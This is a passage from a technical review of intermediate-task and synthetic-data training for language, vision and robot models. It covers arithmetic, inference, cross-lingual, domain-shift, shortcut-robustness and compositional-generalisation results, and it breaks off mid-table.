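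A result from another model makes this explanation less likely. *Turning Tables* (Yoran, Talmor and Berant, 2021) fine-tuned T5-Base on DROP. T5 learns to generate text during pre-training, yet it scored only 43.7 on number answers, about the same as GenBERT without synthetic data. The two models differ in size and in how they split up numbers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that learning to generate text doesn't teach a model arithmetic. The synthetic expressions also contain no passages, so the 18.9-point gain from training on them can't come from practice at DROP's reading format.

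GenBERT's weights helped much less in models that already had a calculator. When Geva and colleagues put them into two such models, the share of exactly correct answers rose by about two percentage points in each. We would expect this if the synthetic data mainly teach arithmetic that a model otherwise lacks.

It is less clear how far the skill generalises. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) objects that the synthetic passages were designed to resemble DROP, with the same two subjects (American football and history), similar vocabulary, the same operations and similar ranges of numbers. It raises the same objection about the word problems, which were meant to show that GenBERT's skill carried over without further training. The sentence templates come from the corpus behind AddSub, one of the three word-problem sets.

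The objection is fair for DROP but weaker for AddSub. Training on the expressions alone, which contain no sentences, raised the AddSub score to 22.8, and adding the passages, with their borrowed templates, raised it no further. The operations still matched, though, because the researchers kept only addition and subtraction problems. Every model failed completely on problems with more than three numbers, although the training expressions had up to four.

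Of 100 DROP errors examined, 43 either needed a skill the generators didn't cover, such as sorting, or weren't numerical. A designer who uses this approach has to keep adding generators to cover more skills.

### Which generated skills mattered?

Yoran and colleagues wrote 16 generators that draw facts from Wikipedia tables. For example, one generator uses a table of Chelsea's 1990–91 League Cup matches to write a question about which of two rounds had the higher attendance. It turns the relevant cells into sentences, adds some irrelevant sentences, shuffles them all and computes the answer. The generators produced 4.8 million questions from 176,000 tables, with a far wider vocabulary than GenBERT's data. Half of the training batches came from T5's original pre-training task.

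The added stage raised T5-Large from 64.6 to 72.2 on DROP. The researchers did not retrain the model with one generator left out at a time, so the study has no true ablation of skills. But every question type got the same amount of extra training beforehand, so the differences between types are informative.

| Question type, T5-Large | Without the stage | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical values (IIRC, relevant text supplied) | 10.9 | 51.2 |
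| Time between two dates (DROP) | 45.4 | 80.4 |
| Comparison (MMQA) | 69.3 | 81.0 |
| Counting (DROP) | 86.7 | 89.2 |
| Composition, or chaining two facts (MMQA) | 71.8 | 71.9 |
| Stretches of text (IIRC, relevant text supplied) | 77.7 | 78.4 |

IIRC asks questions about Wikipedia passages, many of which need information from linked pages, and MMQA combines text, tables and images.

Comparison and composition questions are the most useful pair for telling whether the gain comes from practising the format or the skill. T5-Large started at about 70 on both, and the synthetic data included both, but only comparison improved. Practice at the format should have helped both. Yoran and colleagues think T5 had already learned composition in pre-training. The generated composition questions may also have been too unlike MMQA's. Under either explanation, the gain depends on the skill being practised.

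The exact balance of skills mattered less. The researchers compared an even mixture with one that draws more questions from the generators on which the model still fails:

share of generator s = error rate on s / sum of the error rates on all generators

On DROP, the even mixture scored 71.4 and the error-based one 72.2, so most of the gain came from including all the generators. The error-based rule wastes training time on a generator with faulty answers, because the model never improves on it. When the researchers gave one of two generators random answers, the error-based rule did worse than an even split. A rule based on the rate of improvement avoided this problem.

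### Inference examples from the target's own text

Rules define the right answer in arithmetic, but not in sentiment analysis or paraphrase detection. *STraTA* therefore keeps a task that already helps many targets, natural language inference, and changes its subject matter. Its T5 generator works from the target task's own unlabelled sentences. A film review that mentions "a cast of a-list brit actors" led to these:

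| Requested label | Gist of the generated sentence |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are British actors in the cast |
| Neutral | Nicole Kidman and Charlie Chaplin are among the British stars in the film |
| Contradiction | All the actors were unknown newcomers |

BERT then trains on the filtered pairs, on MNLI and finally on the target. The table gives BERT-large's average over 12 targets.

| Labelled target examples | No extra stage | MNLI only | Synthetic pairs, then MNLI |
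|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per class | 62.4 | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| 1,024 in total | 80.0 | 82.7 | 84.1 |
| All | 85.3 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

MNLI can substitute for C here because it has the same format and requires the same judgement but doesn't use the target's text. In each row, MNLI accounts for about two thirds of the gain and the synthetic pairs account for the rest. With all the labelled data, nearly half of the total gain comes from RTE.

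The comparison shows that MNLI alone is not as good, but not that the subject matter of the synthetic pairs is the reason. The pairs were added to MNLI, so the model trained on more inference data. A network about nine times the size of BERT-large generated them, and some of its knowledge may have passed into the smaller model. The comparison lacks a control that adds an equal number of pairs generated by the same network from another task's text.

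The full method also includes self-training, which has a separate effect. After learning from the few labelled examples, the model labels all the unlabelled ones. A new copy, starting from the weights the model had before it saw the target task, trains on both sets and labels the texts again, and so on. With eight labelled examples per class, BERT-large's averages were:

| Starting point | Without self-training | With self-training |
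|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 62.4 | 74.1 |
| After MNLI | 70.7 | 79.6 |
| After synthetic pairs and MNLI | 75.4 | 80.8 |

Self-training reduced the advantage of the synthetic pairs over plain MNLI from 4.8 points to 1.2. Both methods learn from the same unlabelled text, which may be why their gains largely overlap. Someone who plans to self-train anyway would gain little from building the generator.

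In the best-known result from *STraTA*, eight labelled reviews per class gave 91.7 on SST-2, close to the 92.4 from ordinary fine-tuning on all 67,000. Self-training with MNLI and no synthetic pairs already reached 89.7. The method also used the text of those 67,000 reviews, and it used another 256 labelled reviews to decide when to stop training. Without the 256, the smaller BERT-base dropped from 90.1 to 86.6 on SST-2 and from 86.3 to 80.6 on SciTail, a science entailment task. *STraTA* also warns that inference data may not help with tasks such as judging grammar, and its 12 targets don't include CoLA, a grammar task.

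### Data made for another benchmark

A comparison like the one missing from that study has been made for models that handle images. In *SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026), BAGEL-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images, creates its own practice problems. For each unlabelled test question, the model writes a new question and a short answer, then makes an image to fit them. Because it writes the answer before making the image, it can produce a correct example without being able to solve the test question. It then trains on these examples and takes the test without further training on labelled target data.

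The researchers trained BAGEL on data made for one benchmark and tested it on another, for 50 pairs of benchmarks. The average relative gain was 4.3% when both benchmarks came from the same domain, such as documents or general questions about pictures, and 0.5% when they didn't. Training on data made for the tested benchmark itself gave 6.4%, but that figure averages over all 17 benchmarks, so it isn't perfectly comparable with the other two.

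The 0.5% figure is evidence against the idea that any practice at answering questions about images is enough, but the gains varied widely between benchmarks. OK-VQA, which asks questions that need outside knowledge, improved by 44.0% with its own data and accounts for about 40% of the overall gain. It also improved by 9.6 to 36.0% with data made for other benchmarks. BAGEL often calls answerable questions "unanswerable", and training on any short, definite answers might correct this. That could explain much of the gain on OK-VQA, the largest of any benchmark, without any benefit specific to its own data.

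Synthetic data made for one benchmark can also lower the score on another. Examples made for VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs, lowered the score on the Chinese version of MM-Bench, a broad multiple-choice test, by 10.4%. But data made for OK-VQA raised the VizWiz score by 16.9%, compared with about 13% for data made for VizWiz itself. Kaya and colleagues point out that they made all their data for some benchmark, so they have not tested fully generic synthetic data.

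The study tests the advice to vary the examples. In a simplified version of the method, removing the instructions to diversify them cut the average gain from 4.35% to 3.47%. The share of correct examples rose from 81.8% to 85.6%, so the more varied data produced a larger gain despite having more errors.

Real data usually helped more than synthetic data. The researchers compared 2,000 synthetic examples with 2,000 human-labelled ones, again using the simplified method. On the six benchmarks where synthetic data helped by more than 2%, its gain was between 7% and 79% of the gain from real data.

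### When almost any text will do

Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to make generally useful text, with no particular target in mind. They started with two copies of GPT-2. One generated text, and the other, the learner, trained on that text before fine-tuning on seven GLUE tasks. In three of the four variants they also trained the generator, with a different reward in each. Their main method rewarded text that improved the learner's predictions on everything generated so far.

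| Generated text | Repeated four-token sequences | GLUE average | Average without CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| From unchanged GPT-2 | 1.6% | 76.0 | 82.3 |
| Reward for progress on all text so far | 0.7% | 76.7 | 82.6 |
| Reward for progress on the latest text | 0.2% | 76.3 | 82.5 |
| Reward for predictable text | 46.8% | 75.9 | 82.3 |

Every variant raised the average by at least two points, even the one in which almost half of the sequences were repeats. The unchanged GPT-2, a good control for the main method, gave three quarters of the gain. Su and colleagues describe the differences between variants as small compared with the variation between seeds, and they used only three seeds. They also found that the same amount of real web text worked about as well as their best synthetic text, and that mixtures with half or three quarters real text worked best.

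Most of the gain comes from CoLA, where the score rose from 26.1 to between 37.5 and 41.5. Without the extra stage, the three CoLA runs had a standard deviation of 9.5 points, so at least one of them probably went badly. The extra training may have done little more than make fine-tuning on CoLA reliable, and this simpler explanation seems the better one for this study.

### What happens as real data accumulate?

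The cleanest control for a purpose-built task comes from robotics. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Behavior Priors from Non-Robotic Synthetic Data*, trained a network to predict a robot's next action. The network sees about 1,000 examples of the robot's state and the action that followed, then predicts the actions for new states without changing its weights. Its training data contained no robots, only three kinds of abstract decision problem. In the most useful kind, the state x changes smoothly according to

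x(t+1) = A·x(t) + b + ε

where A makes the old state fade slowly, b is a push that depends on the chosen action, and ε is a little random noise.

The researchers also trained an identical comparison network for equally long on generic tables of made-up data, with the same format and number of possible answers. On four datasets from real robots and vehicles, with 64 possible actions, guessing would be right 1.6% of the time. The network trained on generic tables scored 3.9%, and the one trained on decision problems scored 16.6%. Format and amount of training can't explain that difference. Training on the smoothly changing systems alone worked as well as training on all three kinds together, so the benefit probably comes from gradual change over time.

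A network trained on real robots did much better on the datasets used for training but fell to about chance on the others. The researchers caution that their networks are small and that larger ones may generalise better.

They also fine-tuned the synthetically trained network on real data, so the synthetic stage served much like intermediate fine-tuning. With few real examples, this network beat one trained from scratch, but on some datasets the network trained from scratch overtook it after as few as 1,000 to 5,000 examples. They call this finding preliminary and give no scores.

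The synthetic stage must have made later learning harder on those datasets, because if its head start had merely become unnecessary, the two networks would have performed equally well. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues suspect a conflict between the stages, since the first shows each synthetic dataset once and rewards breadth, while the second repeats a single dataset. The synthetic stage, which covered 15 million datasets, may also have been too long. In the molecule experiments, the largest amounts of synthetic training often left a model worse off than starting from random weights. Testing a shorter synthetic stage with several amounts of real data would help to tell these explanations apart.

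## Do the gains carry over to new subject matter, new languages and tests without shortcuts?

Nearly all the gains described so far were measured on test data that resemble the target task's training data. Probably few intermediate-task studies include an out-of-domain test, though there doesn't seem to be a published count. The large comparisons of task pairs by Pruksachatkun and colleagues, Vu and colleagues, and Weller and colleagues all ranked intermediate tasks by scores on held-out data from the target's own dataset. The exceptions include one study of new languages, one of new subject matter and one with a shortcut test.

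### Robustness, or just a better model?

An out-of-domain score can rise simply because the model has become better at the task in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers and found that accuracy on the usual test photographs almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected set. They therefore measure how far a model exceeds that prediction:

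effective robustness = out-of-domain score − β(in-domain score)

Here β(x) is the expected out-of-domain score of an ordinary model that scores x in-domain. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a line to the scores of 78 models trained without special measures for robustness.

Suppose that models fine-tuned without an intermediate stage follow the line β(x) = 0.8x − 4. The scores below are invented.

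| Intermediate task | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Expected out-of-domain | Out-of-domain transfer gain | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 60 | 60 | – | 0 |
| Task A | 85 | 64 | 64 | +4 | 0 |
| Task B | 85 | 67 | 64 | +7 | +3 |
| Task C | 75 | 58 | 56 | −2 | +2 |

Task A improves the out-of-domain score, but only as much as any other way of gaining five in-domain points would. Task C raises effective robustness but lowers the scores on both tests, which also happens in practice. On a test with video frames, image classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet ResNet-50 models trained this way scored 8.5 points lower than ordinary ones. A useful intermediate stage should therefore improve both the out-of-domain score and effective robustness.

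Fitting the line takes many plain models, but intermediate-task studies usually have only one or two. A rougher check is to compare the in-domain and out-of-domain gains when a study reports both.

### From English to other languages

Phang, Calixto and colleagues (2020), in *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too*, tested whether English intermediate tasks help in other languages. They took XLM-R Large, a relative of RoBERTa pre-trained on text in 100 languages, and trained it on one or all of nine English tasks, then on English data for the target task. They tested it on the nine target tasks in XTREME, a benchmark that covers 40 languages.

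The average score was 73.5 with the best intermediate task for each target and the best of three runs. That is 5.4 points above the published score for XLM-R Large and 8.7 above the team's rerun of it. The table gives F1 scores for the three question-answering targets.

| Target | English training examples | XLM-R, published | XLM-R, rerun | Best model with an intermediate stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
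| Tatoeba (finding a sentence's translation) | none | 57.3 | 31.0 | 81.2 |
| BUCC (finding a sentence's translation) | none | 66.0 | 64.5 | 71.9 |
| TyDiQA (question answering) | 3,696 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 76.0 |
| XQuAD (question answering) | 87,599 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| MLQA (question answering) | 87,599 | 71.6 | 70.2 | 72.4 |
| PAWS-X (paraphrase) | 49,401 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| XNLI (entailment) | 392,702 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
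| Parts of speech | 21,253 | 72.6 | 74.0 | 74.4 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 20,000 | 65.4 | 62.6 | 64.0 |

Tatoeba accounts for about half of the 5.4-point gain, and Tatoeba, BUCC and TyDiQA together account for almost nine tenths. The other six targets gained about one point on average over the published scores.

Tatoeba and BUCC have no training data, so the intermediate task is the last thing the model learns before the test. The model then has to match sentences by the similarity of its internal representations, which pre-training alone does not prepare it to do. Every intermediate task raised the Tatoeba score by more than 40 points over the weak rerun, even QQP and grammatical tagging, which lowered the scores on most other targets. Training on almost any intermediate task seems to have been enough to produce a large gain.

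For TyDiQA, the best intermediate tasks were the two versions of SQuAD, which added about 10 points. They have the same format as TyDiQA and at least 23 times as many examples, so training on them first is close to giving the model more TyDiQA training data. An extra SQuAD stage also raised scores on XQuAD and MLQA by about two points, even though both already use SQuAD as their training data. Phang and colleagues suspect that the usual two passes through SQuAD are too few, in which case longer ordinary fine-tuning would have the same effect.

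On the development data, each of the nine intermediate tasks lowered the median score on entailment and part-of-speech tagging, as did training on all nine together. The small rises in the table for these two tasks may come from picking the best of three runs.

Scores for individual languages allow a rough check of robustness. The next table shows how each language's score changes after intermediate training on English HellaSwag. The target training data are always in English.

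| Target | English | German | Russian | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | +2.7 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| MLQA | +1.8 | −0.3 | – | – |
| TyDiQA | +1.7 | – | −4.0 | −0.9 |
| PAWS-X | +1.5 | +0.3 | – | – |
| Parts of speech | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 | – |
| XQuAD | −0.2 | +1.0 | +0.8 | – |
| XNLI | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

English did better than the other language in 10 of the 14 comparisons. Fine-tuning on HellaSwag mostly improved the model slightly on the tasks in English, and only part of that improvement carried over to the other languages. Reporting only the English scores would have overstated the benefit.

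Phang and colleagues also machine-translated three of the intermediate datasets. On Swahili TyDiQA, training on MNLI in English lowered the score by 0.3 points, while training on MNLI in Swahili raised it by 13.8. Training on HellaSwag in Swahili raised it by 15.6, even though the model did little better than chance on the translated HellaSwag. The model can't have learned much about choosing story endings, so the benefit probably came from working with Swahili text. Translation did not help consistently on other targets, and it sometimes did great harm. Training on QQP in English lowered the score for recognising names in Russian by 18.6 points, and training on QQP in Russian lowered it by 59.1.

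### New subject matter

In relation extraction, a model reads a sentence with two marked names or terms and decides how they are related, for example that one is a type of the other. Labelled data are expensive, and the six-domain dataset CrossRE took seven months and about $19,000 to annotate. In *Silver Syntax Pre-training for Cross-Domain Relation Extraction*, Bassignana, Ginter and colleagues (2023) used a cheaper intermediate task. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, labelled pairs of words in unannotated sentences with relations such as "subject of" or "object of". They chose five relations that often lie on the grammatical path between two related terms.

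They trained BERT on about 20,000 of these pairs, fine-tuned a copy on each CrossRE domain, and tested every copy on all six domains. For comparison, they repeated this with SciERC, a human-labelled relation dataset, as the intermediate task. The table shows the change in F1. The out-of-domain column is the average over the five domains each copy was not fine-tuned on.

| Fine-tuned on | Syntax, in-domain | Syntax, out-of-domain | SciERC, in-domain | SciERC, out-of-domain |
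|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | −4.3 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Politics | +0.8 | −0.1 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| Science | +0.1 | +1.3 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Music | −0.4 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Literature | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Artificial intelligence | +0.4 | +1.4 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Mean | −0.3 | +0.6 | +2.2 | +1.3 |

Bassignana and colleagues report a gain for five of the six models, but their averages include the in-domain test. On out-of-domain tests alone, four of the six gained. Their average improvement of 0.71 points also leaves out the news model, and including it reduces the figure to 0.4. Human-labelled data gained 1.4 points on the same measure, more than three times as much.

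The syntax task is still one of the few that help more out-of-domain than in-domain, even without the news model, whose baseline was very weak. The other five models gained 0.5 points in-domain and 0.8 out-of-domain. These differences are small, though, and the baseline on this test averages only 7.2 out-of-domain.

The pattern has another possible explanation. The sentences for the syntax task came in equal numbers from all six domains, so the model had been trained on text from the "new" domains before the test. Training it to fill in hidden words in the same sentences might have helped just as much, but Bassignana and colleagues did not include that control.

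*MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) is a larger study of reading comprehension that uses ten datasets. Talmor and Berant first trained models on one dataset and tested them directly on others. Even the best choice of training dataset gave scores 31.5% lower, on average, than training on the target dataset. The source of the text matters even when the questions are the same. One dataset pairs the same trivia questions with either web snippets or Wikipedia pages. BERT answered 60.7% of questions correctly on the snippets after training on snippets, but 48.4% after training on Wikipedia.

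They then used the datasets as intermediate tasks, training BERT on 75,000 examples from each, followed by at most 15,000 from the target. With the best intermediate dataset, BERT improved on 10 of 11 targets, by 7% on average. A fixed mixture of five datasets did almost as well as the best single one, so practitioners could use it and skip the search. The score on the target with the least data, about 1,300 web queries, rose from 30.8 to 42.6.

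These gains are all in-domain, because each fine-tuned model was tested on the dataset it had just trained on. The results also show that this final stage of training can hide how poorly a model did before it. On WikiHop, whose questions have an unusual artificial form, one model scored 12.6 before seeing any WikiHop data and about 50 afterwards. Talmor and Berant rightly present this as a success for a small amount of target data. But BERT trained on WikiHop alone scored 52.9, so the intermediate stage slightly lowered the final score.

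In *The (In)Effectiveness of Intermediate Task Training For Domain Adaptation and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mohapatra and Mohapatra (2022) compared three models with and without an intermediate stage on six targets. The stage lowered accuracy in 12 of the 18 comparisons. However, the study provides little evidence about robustness, because the test examples came from the same dataset as the target training data. Several pairings were also unpromising, such as training on film reviews before spam detection, or on paraphrases before a task involving the names of listed companies. For two of the three "cross-lingual" targets, the researchers had first translated the foreign text into English.

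The intermediate stage also ran for 100 passes through the data, instead of the usual three or so, which may have made the models too specialised. Some of the test sets were tiny. One dataset had 200 film reviews, with 60 used for testing, so BERT's gain of four percentage points there amounts to two or three reviews.

### From generated images to photographs

In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (November 2025), Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues fine-tuned five models on about 1,300 generated pictures, each with one coloured shape on a black background. The models had to identify which of nine regions the shape was in, and every position appeared equally often. The researchers then tested the models on pictures with new combinations of shape and colour and on photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, and reported both scores for each model. They did not add a second stage of fine-tuning on photographs.

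| Model | Generated pictures, before → after | Photographs, before → after | Photographs, after training on 1,300 balanced photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42 → 100 | 30 → 43 | 67 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67 → 100 | 45 → 65 | 64 |
| Molmo | 62 → 96 | 37 → 58 | 45 |
| Qwen2-VL | 61 → 99 | 39 → 60 | 61 |
| CLIP | 12 → 100 | 22 → 22 | 36 |

In four models, a good part of the skill transferred to photographs. CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions and doesn't generate text, had the largest gain on generated pictures but none on photographs. Near-perfect scores on the synthetic task are therefore very weak evidence that the skill will transfer.

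Rizzoli and colleagues also report that synthetic training did better than training on all 161,000 COCO examples. That comparison is weak because training on the full set went badly wrong. The researchers kept the settings they had used for the 1,300 pictures, and one model produced only empty answers afterwards. The 1,300 balanced photographs are a better comparison. Training on them worked about as well as training on generated pictures for two of the models, much better for LLaVA-NeXT and CLIP, and worse for Molmo.

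Adding distractor objects to the generated scenes made them more like photographs, which contain seven objects on average. Three distractors raised LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs from 42 to 54, and five raised Molmo's from 57 to 65. But distractors lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score by five points and stopped CLIP from learning the synthetic task.

### Tests on which shortcuts fail

Many models trained on MNLI treat word overlap as a sign of entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a test generated from templates, to detect this shortcut. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not entail that the manager saw the tourists. PAWS tests for the same shortcut in paraphrase detection, using pairs of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning, such as questions that swap "smart" and "dumb".

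*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough study of whether other tasks help on these tests. It used entailment and paraphrase datasets to help each other and averaged results over five runs. Because it trained on the tasks jointly, its results don't carry over directly to intermediate fine-tuning.

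| Model and target | In-domain, alone → joint | Shortcut test, alone → joint |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MNLI | 84.5 → 83.7 | HANS: 62.5 → 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-base, MNLI | 87.4 → 86.4 | HANS: 74.1 → 72.8 |
| BERT-base, QQP | 90.8 → 91.3 | PAWS: 36.1 → 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, QQP | 91.5 → 91.7 | PAWS: 42.6 → 51.7 |

The in-domain scores hardly moved, so better in-domain performance can't explain the gains of 6 to 10 points on the shortcut tests. Judged by in-domain scores alone, the extra data would have seemed useless. The extra data did not help RoBERTa on HANS.

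Tu and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. QQP contains a few hundred counterexamples to the shortcut, pairs of questions with the same words but different meanings. When the researchers removed 228 of these from QQP's 364,000 training pairs, BERT's PAWS score after joint training dropped from 45.9 to 38.2, close to the 36.1 it reached without any extra data. Removing 228 random pairs lowered the score by only 1.6 points. Removing the counterexamples from the auxiliary MNLI data made little difference. The related tasks therefore helped the model learn from the few counterexamples already in the target data, rather than teaching it to avoid the shortcut.

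The results on HANS fit this account. MNLI has 727 counterexamples, and 85% of them belong to the HANS category in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. Joint training raised BERT's score on that category from 75.8 to 89.5. Its scores on the other two HANS categories, which have few counterexamples in MNLI, rose by 2.8 and 0.4 points.

Longer training also raises HANS scores. Earlier work had fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI for about three passes and scored 53.8 on HANS. Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes and reached 62.5, while the MNLI score barely changed. The gain is larger than the 5.7 points from joint training and requires no other data. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also found that going beyond 10 passes improved HANS scores in every setting it tried. A fair test of an intermediate stage on HANS should therefore give the plain model at least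 as many training steps.

Evidence on sequential training is very limited. *HUBERT Untangles BERT to Improve Transfer across NLP Tasks* (2019) fine-tuned BERT and a modified version of it on MNLI and then on SNLI, and tested both on HANS. Adding the SNLI stage affected the two models very differently. But scores on HANS also varied widely between runs that did equally well on MNLI, so a comparison like this needs many runs to be reliable.

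In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant tested whether BERT-large relies on shortcuts in reading comprehension, using SQuAD passages with a misleading sentence added to each. The model answered 60.4% of questions correctly after training on SQuAD, and 66.7% after training on five datasets together. This was also joint training, and without both models' scores on ordinary SQuAD, it is hard to tell whether the gain reflects robustness or general improvement.

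### Which failures can earlier training repair?

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, propose as a rule of thumb that pre-training can help when a model fails on new data because it extrapolates poorly, but not when it fails because of bias in the training data. A model has to extrapolate when the test contains something absent from the training data, as when a model trained on daytime photographs has to work at night. Bias can cause failure even on kinds of examples the model has seen. If 90% of the cats in a set of photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a model may learn to judge by the background and then fail on outdoor cats, although it was trained on some.

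The argument starts from logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights w. For an input x with label y (1 or −1), the loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Each training step changes the weight on feature j by an amount proportional to xⱼ, the value of that feature. If a feature is zero in every training example, its weight never changes and keeps whatever value it had at the start. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove the general version. If training runs until the loss is as low as possible, the final weights are

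ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights that the training data do not touch)

where w* depends only on the training data. Earlier training can change only the second term. It therefore affects what the model does with kinds of input that are missing from the training data. It has no effect on inputs that vary only in ways the training data cover, and any shortcut in those data ends up in w* whatever the starting point.

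Real networks are more complicated, so the researchers tested the rule on image classifiers. Pre-trained models had almost no effective robustness when the training images had a colour tint that partly predicted the label and the test images had a random tint. They had substantial effective robustness when only the test images were tinted, or when the test images were upside down. The results were similar on natural test sets. None of 55 pre-trained models exceeded the trend by more than 1.8 points on new photographs much like the original ones, but some far exceeded it on sketches.

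Bias can be remedied by changing the target data. In one collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so models trained on it use gender to predict hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of just 64 images, all of women, by pairing each photograph with a copy in which the hair colour was edited. A pre-trained model fine-tuned on these 64 images was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. Pre-training let the model extrapolate from women to men, and the edited pairs removed the gender shortcut.

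Cohen-Wang and colleagues studied pre-training, but the mathematics applies to any starting point, including the weights after an intermediate stage. The rule fits the language studies reasonably well. English target data contains no Swahili, so the model's handling of Swahili depends on earlier training, and intermediate data in Swahili made a large difference on TyDiQA. The syntax task helped more in new domains, which the rule also predicts. But the rule only identifies where earlier training can help and doesn't guarantee that it will. XNLI has the same gap between English training data and tests in other languages, and no intermediate task closed it.

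Tu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the rule, since training on related tasks reduced the use of a shortcut in the target data. However, joint training adds the extra data to the final loss, so it changes w* as well as the starting point. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer another answer, which is that when a bias is so strong that counterexamples are very rare, learning from those few is itself a kind of extrapolation. In one of their tests, pre-training helped somewhat when 90% of the images had the misleading tint. This answer keeps the rule consistent with the results but makes it less precise, because it is unclear how rare counterexamples must be before learning from them counts as extrapolation.

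The theorem's assumption that training reaches the lowest possible loss matters here too. BERT's HANS score keeps rising long after the usual three passes over the training data, so standard fine-tuning stops while the model is still learning from the counterexamples. An intermediate stage could speed up that learning and reduce the model's use of a shortcut without contradicting the theorem.

HANS also measures more than bias. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), models scored 93.6% on non-entailed pairs with high word overlap from MNLI, but 56.2% on such pairs from HANS. The HANS pairs often use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as sentences that begin with "Probably". Some failures on HANS are thus failures to extrapolate, and earlier training might repair these.

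### When the generator has shortcuts of its own

A program that makes training data can introduce shortcuts that nobody intended. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), BERT scored well on generated logic problems of the kind it had trained on, but failed on problems sampled in other ways. It had learned statistical cues instead of the rules of logic. Some of these cues are inherent in the task. For example, the more rules a problem has, the more conclusions follow from them, so a long list of rules is some evidence that a statement is true. There can be countless such cues, many complicated, and a designer can't balance them all. Rizzoli and colleagues could balance the positions in their pictures because there were only nine regions.

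Whether a shortcut learned in the intermediate stage survives should depend on the target data. For example, a generator of entailment examples might put the word "not" in every contradiction and nowhere else. Enough fine-tuning on target data where "not" appears with all three labels should correct the shortcut. But if the target data never contain the word, the final stage will not change how the model handles it. In-domain tests would then miss the problem, and the model would fail on later inputs that contain "not".

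In experiments with images, *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that biases from pre-training can persist after fine-tuning on data that don't contain them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that was pre-trained on a collection with a "tennis ball" category and remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on a dataset without that category. A model trained only on the second dataset did not have this sensitivity. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that models inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them, often with little loss in performance. For a synthetic intermediate task, this means checking which cues give away the label in the generated data and including target examples where each cue points to the wrong label.

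## Do the gains carry over to longer inputs and new structures?

A synthetic intermediate task should help most when the target data fit more than one rule. Suppose the target task is to delete leading zeros from strings of digits, and whenever a training string has leading zeros, the next digit is a 1. A model could learn to delete all leading zeros or to delete them only before a 1. Both rules fit the training data, but they give different answers for 0021. Neither more training examples of the same kind nor an in-domain test would distinguish between the two rules.

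Intermediate data can demonstrate the right kind of rule, because a program can generate thousands of tasks that follow it. Tests of structural generalisation also consist of inputs missing from the target data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that earlier training can matter for such inputs.

### The benchmarks

Most target tasks in this research are semantic parsing tasks, in which a model translates a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, such as a database query.

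| Dataset | Task | What is new in the structural tests |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN | Turn commands into actions ("jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP) | Longer action sequences, or new combinations of commands |
| COGS | Turn template-made English sentences into logical formulas | Phrases in new positions, deeper nesting |
| SLOG | The same as COGS | 17 kinds of new structure |
| GeoQuery | Turn 880 questions about US geography into queries | Longer questions, or new combinations |
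| ATIS | Turn questions about flights into database queries | Four or more conditions, after training on at most three |

Overall scores on COGS are a poor measure of how well a model handles new structures. Zhu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* that 18,000 of its 21,000 generalisation examples only put a known word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object after training on it as a subject. The other 3,000 test new structures. For example, a model trained on "Noah ate the cake on the plate" must interpret "The cake on the plate burned". A model that got every word example right and every structural example wrong would still score 85.7%. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), researchers created SLOG to cover more kinds of structure.

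For GeoQuery and one version of SCAN, researchers divide an existing dataset so that the training and test sets combine the same elements differently. If combination k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, they look for a division that maximises

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

The divergence is 0 when both sets have the same mix of combinations and 1 when they have none in common.

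### Simulating small machines

A finite-state transducer is a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and writes output as it goes. It remembers only which of a few states it is in. This one deletes leading zeros:

| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Next state |
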